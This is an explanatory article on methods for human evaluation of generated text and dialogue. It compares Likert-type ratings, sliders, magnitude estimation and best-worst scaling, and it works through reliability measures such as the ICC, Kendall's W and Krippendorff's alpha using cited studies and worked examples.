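# Likert ratings, magnitude estimation and best-worst scaling in the human evaluation of dialogue and generated text

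## What are the three ways of rating generated text, and how is their reliability measured?

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge text that a computer has written, such as a chatbot's reply or a summary of a news article. Researchers use these judgments to compare systems and to check automatic measures of quality. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, scored chatbot responses for readability and coherence by formula and compared the scores with human ratings of the same responses. The correlations ran from −0.13 to 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Language models now do some of the judging too, but developers usually test models used this way by correlating their scores with human ratings.

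Raters judge each text, called an item, on a criterion such as fluency or coherence. In Likert-type rating, a rater scores each item on a scale with a few ordered points, usually five to seven. In magnitude estimation, a rater gives each item a number in proportion to the one already assigned to a reference item. In best-worst scaling, a rater picks the best and worst items from a small set.

### One dialogue, judged three ways

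Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they will miss their sister's graduation because their train was cancelled. Three systems each produce a response. Response A is "Could a coach, or a friend with a car, still get you there in time?" Response B is "I'm sorry to hear that." Response C is "Graduations are a great time to travel by train." Raters judge the responses on coherence, which is how well each one fits the conversation.

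Santhanam and Shaikh ran all three methods on one set of material like this, with 50 conversations and 40 crowdworkers per method. (The responses came from small neural models of the time, far weaker than any chatbot of 2026.) Their Likert-type scale had six points, with 6 as the best. For magnitude estimation the rater also saw a response that a person had written, worth 100, and could give each system's response any number from 0 to 999. A rater who finds B half as good as the human response gives it 50. For best-worst scaling the rater put the responses in order from best to worst, which with three items comes to the same thing as picking the two extremes. One rater's answers on the train conversation might look like this:

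| Response | Likert-type rating (1 to 6) | Magnitude estimation (reference = 100) | Best-worst scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 110 | best |
| B | 4 | 50 | |
| C | 1 | 10 | worst |

All three columns give the same order, but they hold different amounts of information. The last column doesn't show whether A was excellent or just the least bad of a poor set, though it also didn't require the rater to decide what a 4 means. Best-worst scaling normally uses sets of four items, called tuples. Picking the best and worst items in a tuple gives the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the middle two unordered (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017, *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*). Researchers then compute each item's score from how often it was picked as best and as worst across many tuples.

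### Two choices inside each method

Each method determines both what answers a rater can give (a few fixed options, or any number or position) and how many items the rater sees at once (one or several). *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) separated these two choices by introducing a variant of magnitude estimation, also called RankME, in which the rater sees several systems' outputs for the same input and gives each one a number.

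| | One item at a time | Several items together |
|---|---|---|
| A few fixed answers | Likert-type rating | best-worst scaling |
| Any number or position | slider, plain magnitude estimation | RankME |

Novikova and colleagues classify plain magnitude estimation as direct assessment, because the rater doesn't compare the systems' outputs with each other. This is a little debatable, since the rater does compare the item with a reference.

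If a team switches from Likert-type rating to RankME and agreement goes up, the result alone doesn't show whether the freer numbers or the side-by-side display caused it. Novikova and colleagues also ran plain magnitude estimation, so each comparison changes only one of the two. Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, changed only the answer format. Raters chose from seven labelled points in one case and moved a pointer along a line in the other, seeing one item at a time in both.

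### Four things to want from a method

Belz and Kow also measured four properties that are easy to confuse. Their raters judged image descriptions and weather forecasts, most of them generated by machines and some written by people.

*Reliability* is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same items give the same result. Mostly this means agreement between different raters.

*Self-consistency*, which Belz and Kow call stability, is how consistently a rater gives the same judgements on different occasions. They ran two of their experiments twice with the same people, and the correlations between first and second scores were between 0.59 and 0.70. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate how positive 180 words and phrases were on a nine-point scale, then rate them again minutes to days later. In 37% of cases, the worker gave the term a different score the second time.

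*Sensitivity* is how many real differences between systems a method detects with a given amount of data. Belz and Kow approximated it by counting statistically significant differences, though a significant difference need not be a real one. Their image descriptions came from eight sources, and fluency ratings on the seven-point scale differed significantly for 14 of the 28 pairs of sources.

*Validity* is how far the scores reflect the quality that the researchers set out to measure. It is hard to establish because there is usually nothing outside the ratings to check them against. Belz and Kow had an outside check only for the adequacy of image descriptions, not for their fluency. In a separate experiment, people read each description and tried to pick out the image it described. Average adequacy ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93 with how often they succeeded, though across only eight sources.

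High reliability does not guarantee validity. Suppose a fourth response to the stranded traveller gives, in polished English, the departure time of a replacement bus that does not exist. If three raters all give it a 6 for accuracy without checking the timetable, they agree perfectly but are wrong. Adding thirty raters who also don't check would make the average more stable but no more accurate.

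Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analysed 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately on the same four criteria. For coherence, the reliability of the average score was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, so either panel would pass an ordinary reliability check. Yet the correlation between the two panels' average scores was only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the criterion. The crowd's scores varied with the news article being summarised, but hardly at all with which of the 16 systems had written the summary. For the experts, the system accounted for 18 to 34% of the variance. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and the two panels also worked differently (the experts saw each other's scores before their second round). But the crowd's scores would have been almost no use for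 ranking the systems, however well the crowdworkers agreed with each other.

### Consistency and absolute agreement

The usual coefficient for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a simple model in which every score is a sum:

score = overall mean + item's deviation from it + rater's bias + noise

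The bias is a rater's general harshness or leniency. The ICC is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. It has two main forms, which differ in whether harshness counts against the raters:

- absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + noise variance)
- consistency = item variance / (item variance + noise variance)

Take four items and three raters, where the third rater is always exactly one point harsher than the other two.

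| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Item 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Item 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

These scores contain no noise, because the item and the rater together determine each score. The item averages are one point apart, which gives an item variance of 1.67. The raters' averages are 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5, which gives a rater variance of 0.33. So consistency is 1.67 / 1.67 = 1, and absolute agreement is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.33) = 0.83.

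Real ratings contain noise, and the variances then have to come from an analysis of variance, which yields a mean square for items (MSI), one for raters (MSR) and one for the leftover error (MSE). With n items and k raters, the formulas for a single rater are:

- consistency = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1) MSE)
- absolute agreement = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1) MSE + (k/n)(MSR − MSE))

In the example MSI is 5, MSR is 1.33 and MSE is 0, and the formulas return the same 1 and 0.83.

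Whether to measure consistency or absolute agreement depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology paper, recommends consistency for ranking items by their average rating and absolute agreement for selecting items above a fixed score. For generated text, it also matters which raters score which systems. A harsh rater who scores every system lowers all their scores alike, but if different raters score different systems, the one given the harsh rater looks worse than it is. For a rater's consistency with their own earlier scores, *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* always recommends absolute agreement, which seems right. Belz and Kow's test-retest figures, for example, are ordinary correlations, so a rater who scored every item a full point lower the second time would still have had a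 perfect 1.

A gap between consistency and absolute agreement points to bias between raters. Santhanam and Shaikh report a consistency of 0.75 and an absolute agreement of 0.59 for readability on the Likert-type scale, so some of their raters tended to score higher than others. For best-worst ranking, both figures were 0.75. They match because of the method, so the match is little evidence about the raters. Anyone who ranks three responses must assign one first, one second and one third place, so no rater can be harsher than another.

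Every version of the ICC also depends on how much the items differ. If the same three raters, with the same one-point quirk, score four items that deserve 3, 3, 4 and 4, the item variance falls to 0.33 and absolute agreement drops from 0.83 to 0.50, even though the raters are no worse. A study that mixes terrible systems with good ones will therefore tend to report higher agreement than a study of systems of similar quality.

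### Kendall's W, Krippendorff's alpha and split-half reliability

Kendall's W, which Belz and Kow used, measures how closely raters' rankings agree. Each rater's scores are converted to ranks, and the ranks for each item are added up. The totals spread out if the raters agree and bunch together if they rank at random. The formula is W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where m is the number of raters, n is the number of items and S is the sum of squared deviations of the totals from their mean. W is 1 when the rankings are unanimous and 0 when the totals are all equal. In the four-item example the totals are 3, 6, 9 and 12, so S is 45 and W is 1. Like the consistency ICC, W is unaffected by the harsh rater's lower scores. How much agreement a given W represents depends on the number of raters. A W of 0.5 means an average rank correlation of zero with two raters, but about 0.48 with 22. Belz and Kow's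 values ran from 0.45 to 0.73, with 22 raters for the forecasts and 8 for the image descriptions.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement among ratings of the same item and De is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) attributes alpha's popularity to its flexibility, since it works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and lets the researcher choose what counts as a large disagreement. That choice can change alpha substantially. With squared differences, Do in the example is 0.67 and De is 3.21, so alpha is 0.79. The nominal version, which treats a 4 against a 5 as being as serious a disagreement as a 1 against a 5, gives 0.21 for the same ratings.

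| Coefficient, for the same twelve ratings | Value |
|---|---|
| ICC, consistency, one rater | 1.00 |
| Kendall's W | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one rater | 0.83 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.79 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, nominal | 0.21 |

The spread isn't always so wide. In *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), three raters using a six-point scale reached an alpha of 0.81 and an ICC of 0.84. The paper describes that ICC as a measure of "absolute consistency" but gives the formula for plain consistency, so it helps to check the formula as well as the name.

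Alpha, like the ICC, can be low when ratings fall within a narrow range, even if the raters nearly agree. Two raters in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) scored the coherence of machine-written justifications. Their scores were within one point in 92% of cases, but alpha was −0.043, slightly worse than chance. The items differed so little that shuffling the ratings would have produced about as much disagreement.

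Best-worst scaling needs a different measure of reliability, because one rater's picks do not give a score for every item. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used split-half reliability. They randomly divided the judgements of each tuple into two halves, computed a full set of item scores from each half, and correlated the two sets. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the correlations. The same procedure works for ratings, so it can be used to compare the two methods. However, "split-half reliability" can refer to different quantities. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had up to ten ratings per item in each half. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) broadly followed this procedure, but drew two of the ten ratings for each item and correlated those, which measures the reliability of single ratings.

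### One rater or the average of many

How many ratings stand behind each score is the easiest thing to overlook and has the largest effect. Researchers almost always average over raters, and an average is steadier than its parts. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the gain. If r is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of k raters is

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Han and colleagues collected ten ratings for each of 100 product reviews and found a single-rater ICC of 0.74 on a seven-point scale. For ten raters, the formula gives 7.4 / 7.66, or about 0.97 (their table has 0.96). The gain is much larger when single-rater reliability is low. If r is 0.07, meaning that 93% of the variance in one person's scores has nothing to do with the items, the formula gives 2.8 / 3.73, or about 0.75, for forty raters.

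The formula predicts reliability well in practice. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, repeated the ratings for a well-known dataset in which 13 people had rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words. Using just two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted the reliability they measured by comparing whole panels of up to 13. In the original data, the ICC was 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the average of all 13. They recommend reporting both, since the single-rater figure describes the rating process and the averaged figure describes the scores that people go on to use. Averaging cannot remove an error that the raters share. Narayanan's crowdworkers had a single-rater reliability of 0.49 for coherence, which rose to 0.83 when five ratings were averaged, but their scores still did not separate the systems.

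So coefficients of different kinds, or from panels of different sizes, cannot be compared directly. For example, *PsyAgent* (2026) gives ICCs of 0.56 to 0.65 for Likert-type ratings of dialogue and a nominal alpha of 0.52 for choices between two dialogues. The higher ICCs don't show that the ratings were more reliable, because they describe an average over raters, while the alpha describes individual choices. If the same three people did both tasks, the ICCs are equivalent to roughly 0.30 to 0.38 per rater, which is lower than the alpha for the choices.

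Santhanam and Shaikh do not state which kind of ICC they report, but it is very probably the reliability of the raters' averaged scores, not of a single rater's. For Likert-type readability, consistency was 0.75 with all 40 raters, 0.58 for the 15 slower ones and 0.61 for the 25 faster ones. Splitting the panel should lower an averaged coefficient in both groups, but not a single-rater one. A single-rater value of 0.07 would predict averaged values of 0.53 for the slower group and 0.65 for the faster one, fairly close to those reported. Individual raters therefore very probably agreed very little, despite the 0.75 for the full panel.

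The same arithmetic applies between studies. For the fluency of single outputs, Novikova and colleagues obtained an ICC of 0.42 with RankME and three raters per output. Santhanam and Shaikh used a similar method with forty raters and obtained 0.95 for readability, though they mark this value as not statistically significant, which is odd for one so high. Novikova and colleagues don't specify the kind of ICC either. If their 0.42 is for a single rater, the average of forty such raters would have an ICC of 0.97. If it is for the average of three raters, the average of forty would have an ICC of 0.91, so in either case panel size alone could explain the difference between 0.42 and 0.95.

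## How do Likert-type ratings and sliders work, and where do raters go wrong?

Most language researchers would call the six-point coherence rating of the train responses a Likert scale. The psychologist Rensis Likert, who described his method in 1932, meant something else. His respondents read several statements on one subject and marked how far they agreed with each, and he added up the answers. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, keep the name for that kind of sum. A Likert scale for coherence might look like this:

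| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| The response fits what the user wrote. | 5 | 4 |
| The response takes the cancelled train into account. | 5 | 2 |
| The response moves the conversation forward. | 5 | 1 |
| Sum | 15 | 7 |

Adding up scores on several statements increases reliability much as averaging over raters does, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the increase if you count statements instead of raters. But the statements have to measure the same thing, and Amidei and colleagues recommend checking this with a coefficient of internal consistency such as Cronbach's alpha (a different coefficient from Krippendorff's alpha).

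Evaluations of generated text rarely combine answers this way. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations from ten years of conferences on language generation. Of the 37 that used Likert scales, only one combined the answers. The others analysed each question separately, and "Likert-type rating" is a safer name for a question used like this. They usually averaged each question's ratings over raters, though statisticians dispute whether ordered labels should be averaged.

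### How common ratings are

In the same review, 63% of the papers used a rating or Likert scale, most often with five points. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, coded 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 that had people judge longer generated texts. They found Likert scales in 22% and other numeric scales in 21%, so at most 43% used either. Binary judgements, such as yes or no, appeared in 26%, pairwise comparisons in 22% and rankings in 3%. Ratings seem to have become less common, though the two reviews cover different conferences, and Mei and colleagues left out machine translation, where scores out of 100 are common. The panels were small, most often three raters, and the median study had people judge 170 texts.

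Human evaluation overall has become less common too. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found it in 51% of papers on text generation in 2020 and 43% in 2025. In 2025, 46% of papers used a language model as a judge. After adjustment for year, task and conference, papers that used a model as a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers that did not, which suggests that models have not simply replaced human raters.

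### Harshness, crowding and drift

Some raters are harsher than others, and this can affect scores more than the quality of the systems does. Belz and Kow reported F-ratios, which compare the differences between group averages with the scatter inside the groups. For the fluency of image descriptions on the seven-point scale, the ratio was 27.4 when they grouped scores by rater and 13.3 when they grouped them by source. The two ratios are directly comparable because there were eight raters and eight sources, with 112 scores for each. They imply that the rater accounted for 18% of the variance and the source for just under 10%. For the clarity of weather forecasts, the rater accounted for 18% and the source for 33%. Differences in harshness didn't bias the comparison of systems, because every rater saw the same number of texts from each source.

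Raters may also avoid the ends of a scale. Someone might give response C a 2 and save the 1 in case a worse response appears. If they also save the 6, they use only four of the scale's six points. The usual labels on an unmarked line allow for this habit, since Belz and Kow note that designers commonly choose end labels more extreme than any answer a rater is likely to give.

Some raters do give scores near the top of the scale, though. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the yearly evaluation at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, where raters mark the errors in a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. For English literary texts translated into Japanese, the best system averaged 98.4.

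Another problem with averages that high is that scores crowd into one part of the scale. When Yang and colleagues had two people grade 155 automatic classifications from 1 to 5, the averages were 4.45 and 4.81, so the graders hardly used most of the scale. The classifications may really have been good, but such crowding leaves little room to tell a good one from a better one. At WMT in 2025, the best system averaged between 82 and 95 for 13 of the 14 language pairs scored out of 100. A finer scale would not help much. The organisers instead chose harder source texts where they had enough to choose from, and had people judge the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most.

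On a scale with few points, a judgement can also fall between two of them. A rater who thinks response B is better than a 3 but not quite a 4 has to pick one, even though the other is equally accurate. Belz and Kow quote a psychologist, Champney, who in 1941 called this a "constant source of vexation to the conscientious rater". In *TADDLE* (2026), a paper on detecting poor machine-written peer reviews, two people scored the quality of 90 reviews on a five-point scale. They disagreed on 38, 35 of them by exactly one point. Judgements that fall between points would produce this pattern, but so would one rater being slightly harsher. When 1 to 3 counted as low quality and 4 to 5 as high, the two raters still disagreed on 14 reviews.

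Standards can drift during a session. After forty responses as bad as C, "I'm sorry to hear that" may look like a 5 to someone who would have given it a 4 at the start. Belz and Kow showed the texts to each rater in a different random order, which spreads drift across the systems but does not remove it. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, let raters go back and change earlier scores. They point out that many annotation tools don't allow this, so a rater who discovers a new kind of error halfway through cannot rescore earlier texts to account for it. Drift is hard to measure because asking raters to score a text again also picks up ordinary inconsistency, as when raters changed 37% of their sentiment scores on a second attempt.

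Ratings also depend on the preceding text. Response B looks considerate right after C and rather useless right after A. Random order also helps here, since each system's outputs then follow good and bad ones about equally often. Most evidence on the size of this effect comes from texts shown on the same screen, where the contrast should be at least as strong. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators score up to four translations side by side, and a stronger neighbour lowered a translation's score by only about half a point out of 100.

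Crowdworkers' ratings may depend more on which other texts they see. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk* (2021) reports that workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site failed to distinguish machine-written stories from human ones, though English teachers could. The workers' judgements improved when they saw a human story alongside the machine-written one. Machine-written stories were much weaker in 2021 than they are now, so the workers more likely failed because of how they used the scale than because the stories were equally good.

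### Seven points against an unmarked line

If judgements fall between the points of a scale, one remedy is to replace the points with a continuous line. Belz and Kow tested this in six experiments. In the weather experiments, 22 university staff each rated 22 short forecasts for clarity and readability, which took about 15 minutes. One group used seven labelled points and later repeated the task, and another group used a line. In the image experiments, eight linguistics students each rated 112 descriptions for adequacy and fluency in about an hour. One group again used the points and another the line, but this time the line group repeated the task.

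The line had no marks on it. For the forecasts, it had a frowning face at one end and a smiling face at the other. The pointer started in the middle, and the computer stored its final position as a number from 0 to 100.

| | Kendall's W, seven points | Kendall's W, line | Significant differences, seven points | Significant differences, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, clarity | 0.50 (repeat 0.45) | 0.49 | 24 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
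| Forecasts, readability | 0.53 (repeat 0.49) | 0.48 | 23 of 55 | 26 of 55 |
| Images, adequacy | 0.60 | 0.47 (repeat 0.60) | 8 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Images, fluency | 0.64 | 0.68 (repeat 0.73) | 14 of 28 | 15 of 28 |

Neither format was consistently more reliable. The largest gap in the first runs was for adequacy, where W was 0.60 with the points and 0.47 with the line. But when the same people used the line again, W rose to 0.60, so the gap between formats was no larger than the change between two runs with the line.

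The line found 73 significant differences between sources and the points found 69. That is a very small advantage.

The points and the line gave nearly interchangeable average scores for each source, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 on all four criteria. The order of the sources was less stable for the forecasts, with rank correlations of 0.83 for clarity and 0.71 for readability, so two sources with similar averages could easily swap places.

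In the image-identification check, adequacy ratings correlated with correct identification about equally well in both formats, at 0.91 for the points, and 0.87 and then 0.93 for the line. Fluency ratings correlated with it much less, at 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that the raters judged the two criteria separately rather than marking an overall impression twice.

Belz and Kow call the seven-point scale marginally more stable because its test-retest correlations were 0.66 and 0.70, against 0.67 and 0.59 for the line. This is weak evidence because the two repeats used different raters and different texts (forecasts for the seven-point scale and image descriptions for the line), either of which could explain the difference. The repeats are better evidence about averaging. On the seven-point scale, individual clarity scores correlated at only 0.66 between the two runs, but the sources' average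 scores correlated at 0.995, so raters changed their scores for single forecasts a good deal with almost no effect on how the sources compared.

Belz and Kow report that raters strongly preferred the line, but they do not explain how they asked, and no rater used both formats in these experiments. They conclude that lines are at least as good as labelled points and that researchers should use them more widely. The first conclusion seems well supported for the very short texts they used. A typical forecast was a single line of wind directions and speeds, and one image description was "the small blue fan". Raters now often score whole paragraphs, where they have to weigh several strengths and weaknesses in one number.

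### Direct assessment and its successors

Machine translation took up continuous scales on a large scale. In direct assessment, which Yvette Graham and colleagues developed from 2013, a rater sees one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100 with a slider. Researchers then standardise the scores, to correct for harshness and for how much of the scale each rater uses:

standardised score = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

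Suppose two people rate the same three translations:

| | Lenient rater | Harsh rater | Standardised, either rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation 1 | 90 | 60 | 1 |
| Translation 2 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Translation 3 | 70 | 20 | −1 |

The lenient rater's scores have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and the harsh rater's have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. After standardising, their scores agree exactly. Standardising also corrects for raters who avoid the ends of the scale or score everything in the eighties.

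Standardising assumes that the raters saw translations of about the same quality. If the second rater had scored three different translations, all worse, the 60, 40 and 20 might have been fair, and standardising would remove a real difference. It also doesn't correct for drift, since it subtracts one mean for the whole session. With only a few scores per rater, the mean and standard deviation are unreliable. So each rater needs a balanced mix of systems and a fair number of texts.

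Direct assessment was WMT's main method for several years, but a single number does not show what the rater disliked. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes direct assessment as simpler and faster than having experts classify every error, but less reliable. In the paper's alternative, ESA, raters still give a score from 0 to 100, but they first highlight each error and mark it as minor or major. In an English-to-German test on 12 translation systems and one human translation, ESA matched the quality of expert error classification at lower cost.

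WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs in 2025. For the other two, raters classified the errors and a formula turned them into a score. Each ESA score covered a segment of about a paragraph, and Kocmi and colleagues argue that it should be more robust than direct assessment alone because the rater has just looked at the errors. To deal with differences in harshness, the organisers departed from the older method by giving every rater for a language the same control task, which makes harsh and lenient raters visible, and by including the output of several systems in each normal task. They ranked the systems by plain averages of the scores.

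Agreement on the control tasks varied widely by language. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.17 for translations into Maasai, 0.23 for Chinese, 0.28 for Japanese and 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. The Maasai figure may be low partly because scores crowded at the bottom of the scale, since even the best system averaged only 11.5. But no single explanation fits all the languages, and Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed.

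WMT (2026) changed the method again, using scores from contrastive ESA. The rater sees several systems' translations of a document together, marks the errors and still gives each translation its own score. According to *In the Blind* (2026), a paper by a participating team, the published results contain 102,060 annotations of 48 systems.

Contrastive ESA, as Zouhar and colleagues define it, also replaces the free slider with fixed scores from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The guidelines describe five bands of scores. A score of 65 to 80, for example, means a good translation with minor inaccuracies that needs light proofreading. The older ESA slider had short descriptions at only four positions.

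To test the new scale separately from the side-by-side display, Zouhar and colleagues had professionals rate translations from English to Japanese one at a time under each set of instructions. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 15.9 points on average with the old slider and 13.4 with the new scale. A rater's own repeated scores differed by 5.9 and 5.5 points, which is too small a gap to show that either version is more consistent. Zouhar and colleagues also claim that the new scale ranks the systems more stably, but their figures show no improvement (0.964 for the old version and 0.962 for the new).

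These raters preferred steps, rating them 3.8 out of 5 against 3.3 for the free scale, and they liked the detailed descriptions even more. This conflicts with Belz and Kow's result, but these steps are much finer than a seven-point scale, so raters can always find one close to their judgement. The new version also had a better tutorial and clearer guidelines, so the steps themselves may have contributed little to the gain in agreement.

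### How many points does a scale need?

Raters are less precise than almost any scale they use. In a larger experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, again with one translation at a time, two professionals scoring the same translation differed by 20 points out of 100 on average. The average scores of the best and worst of the ten systems differed by only 22 points.

A rough calculation shows that the number of points then matters little. Rounding a judgement to the nearest point adds an error with a variance of w²/12, where w is the distance between points. Seven points spread evenly from 0 to 100 are 16.7 apart, which gives a variance of 23. If two raters' scores differ by an average of 20 on the same range, and their errors follow a bell curve, each rater's scores have an error variance of about 314 before rounding.

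| Answer format, over a range of 0 to 100 | Variance added by rounding | Increase over a variance of 314 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of five | 2 | under 1% |
| Seven points | 23 | 7% |
| Five points | 52 | 17% |
| Two answers | 833 | 265% |

Replacing a seven-point scale with a continuous line should therefore gain very little, as Belz and Kow found. Allowing only two answers loses a lot when the quality varies by degree, which is a reason for caution about the binary judgements in a quarter of recent papers. The calculation assumes that raters use the whole range evenly. If their ratings cluster in the top third, they are effectively using two or three points instead of seven, and the loss is larger.

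In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with at least about a week between sessions on the same material. Because raters could use fractions on every scale, the study tests whether people rate differently out of 5 than out of 100, but cannot show whether five points are enough.

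The figures are ICCs for absolute agreement, for the average of all 12 raters:

| Material (25 items each) | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.951 | 0.976 |
| Toxicity of a text | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.942 |
| Moral choices | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.881 | 0.834 | 0.826 |
| Open-ended chatbot answers | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.862 |
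| Summaries | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| All 150 items | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |

With 12 raters, every scale looks excellent. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the totals correspond to about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single rater, so the differences are larger than they appear. But agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale for chatbot answers and on the 0 to 100 scale for summaries. With 25 items of each kind, some of this is probably due to chance.

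The low overall figure for 0 to 10 is also less general than it looks. In Li and colleagues' separate results for the six men and six women, the men's ICC fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, while the women's barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.932. In such small groups, one or two erratic raters could explain the whole drop. The paper's main recommendation, to use 0 to 5, is based on a different measure, how closely language models' scores match people's. On that measure 0 to 5 scored highest, at 0.853, but 0 to 100 was close behind at 0.840.

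## How does magnitude estimation work, and does it make raters more consistent?

Every rating scale has a highest point, so a rater who has already given one response a 6 out of 6 can't score a better one any higher. In magnitude estimation, raters can usually give the better response a higher number. Each number also has a stated meaning, because it is a multiple of the number given to a reference item, though raters may not actually use the numbers that way.

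### From loudness to sentences

The psychologist S. S. Stevens developed magnitude estimation in the 1950s to measure sensations such as loudness and brightness. He wanted to avoid a weakness of ordinary rating scales, on which the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same to people as the step from 4 to 5. In the simplest version, which *What are we estimating* calls ratio magnitude estimation, a person compares a stimulus with a reference and states their ratio.

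Stevens argued that such answers follow a power law:

perceived strength = constant × (physical strength)^exponent

Perceived loudness grows roughly as the sound's power raised to the exponent 0.3, so a sound with ten times the power seems about twice as loud (10^0.3 is about 2.0).

Bard, Robertson and Sorace brought the method to linguistics in 1996. Linguists often need to know how acceptable a sentence sounds to native speakers, and many relied on their own informal judgments. Bard and colleagues wanted proper experiments and thought that scales with a few points were too coarse. With magnitude estimation they detected fine differences, such as how the class of an Italian verb affects which auxiliary sounds right with it. Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, extended the analogy with brightness and loudness by proposing a similar law for judgments of sentences.

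Supporters of the method acknowledged from the start that the analogy is imperfect. An instrument can measure a lamp's brightness, but only people's judgements can measure how acceptable a sentence is or how coherent a chatbot's reply is.

### Turning raters' numbers into scores

A typical experiment begins with practice on the lengths of lines. In Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, participants saw a reference line with a length of 100 and had to estimate the lengths of other lines to within 30 of the right answer before they could continue. Then they saw a reference sentence with a score of 100, "Who said that my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?", and could give each new sentence any positive number.

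The reference sentence is deliberately awkward. Schütze and Sprouse explain in *Judgment Data* that researchers normally choose a reference from the middle of the range, because if an excellent sentence were set at 100, nearly all the ratings would fall between 0 and 100. The human-written reference that Santhanam and Shaikh used with their rather weak chatbots has this drawback.

In some experiments, each rater also chooses the reference's number. Suppose two people are rating the coherence of the three train responses, with "Trains can be unreliable" as a middling reference. The first person gives the reference a 10 and the second gives it 100.

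| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 1, divided by reference | Rater 2, divided by reference | Logarithm, rater 1 | Logarithm, rater 2 | Standardised, either rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 20 | 400 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Response B | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response C | 5 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The two raters' raw numbers differ widely. Dividing by the reference's number removes the difference in units. Taking logarithms (base 2 here, but any base works) turns ratios into distances, so "twice as good" and "half as good" are equally far from the reference. The second rater's scores are still spread twice as widely as the first's. Standardising the logarithms, as with slider scores, removes that difference too, and the two raters then agree exactly.

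Taking logarithms also reduces the effect of extreme answers. If three raters give a response 50, 100 and 900, the ordinary average is 350, more than three times what two of them gave. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, the cube root of 50 × 100 × 900, which is about 165. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers using this method should ask for positive numbers only.

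Standardising, though, discards the ratios that magnitude estimation was supposed to provide. The first rater called response A four times as good as response C, and the second called it sixteen times as good. Their standardised scores are identical, so they no longer express how many times better A is.

### Do people judge quality in ratios?

That may not matter much, because people may not be able to judge such ratios anyway. Researchers can test this with loudness by asking someone to make a tone twice as loud as a reference, then another three times as loud as that one. If the person can judge ratios, they should reach the same final tone by tripling first and then doubling, or by making a single tone six times as loud as the reference.

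Weskott and Fanselow (2011), in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, describe an experiment in which participants adjusted the loudness of a tone. The order in which they doubled and tripled it made no difference. But doubling and then tripling, which should make a tone six times as loud, produced on average a quieter tone than the instruction to make it "five times as loud". Participants used the numbers consistently, but not according to their mathematical values.

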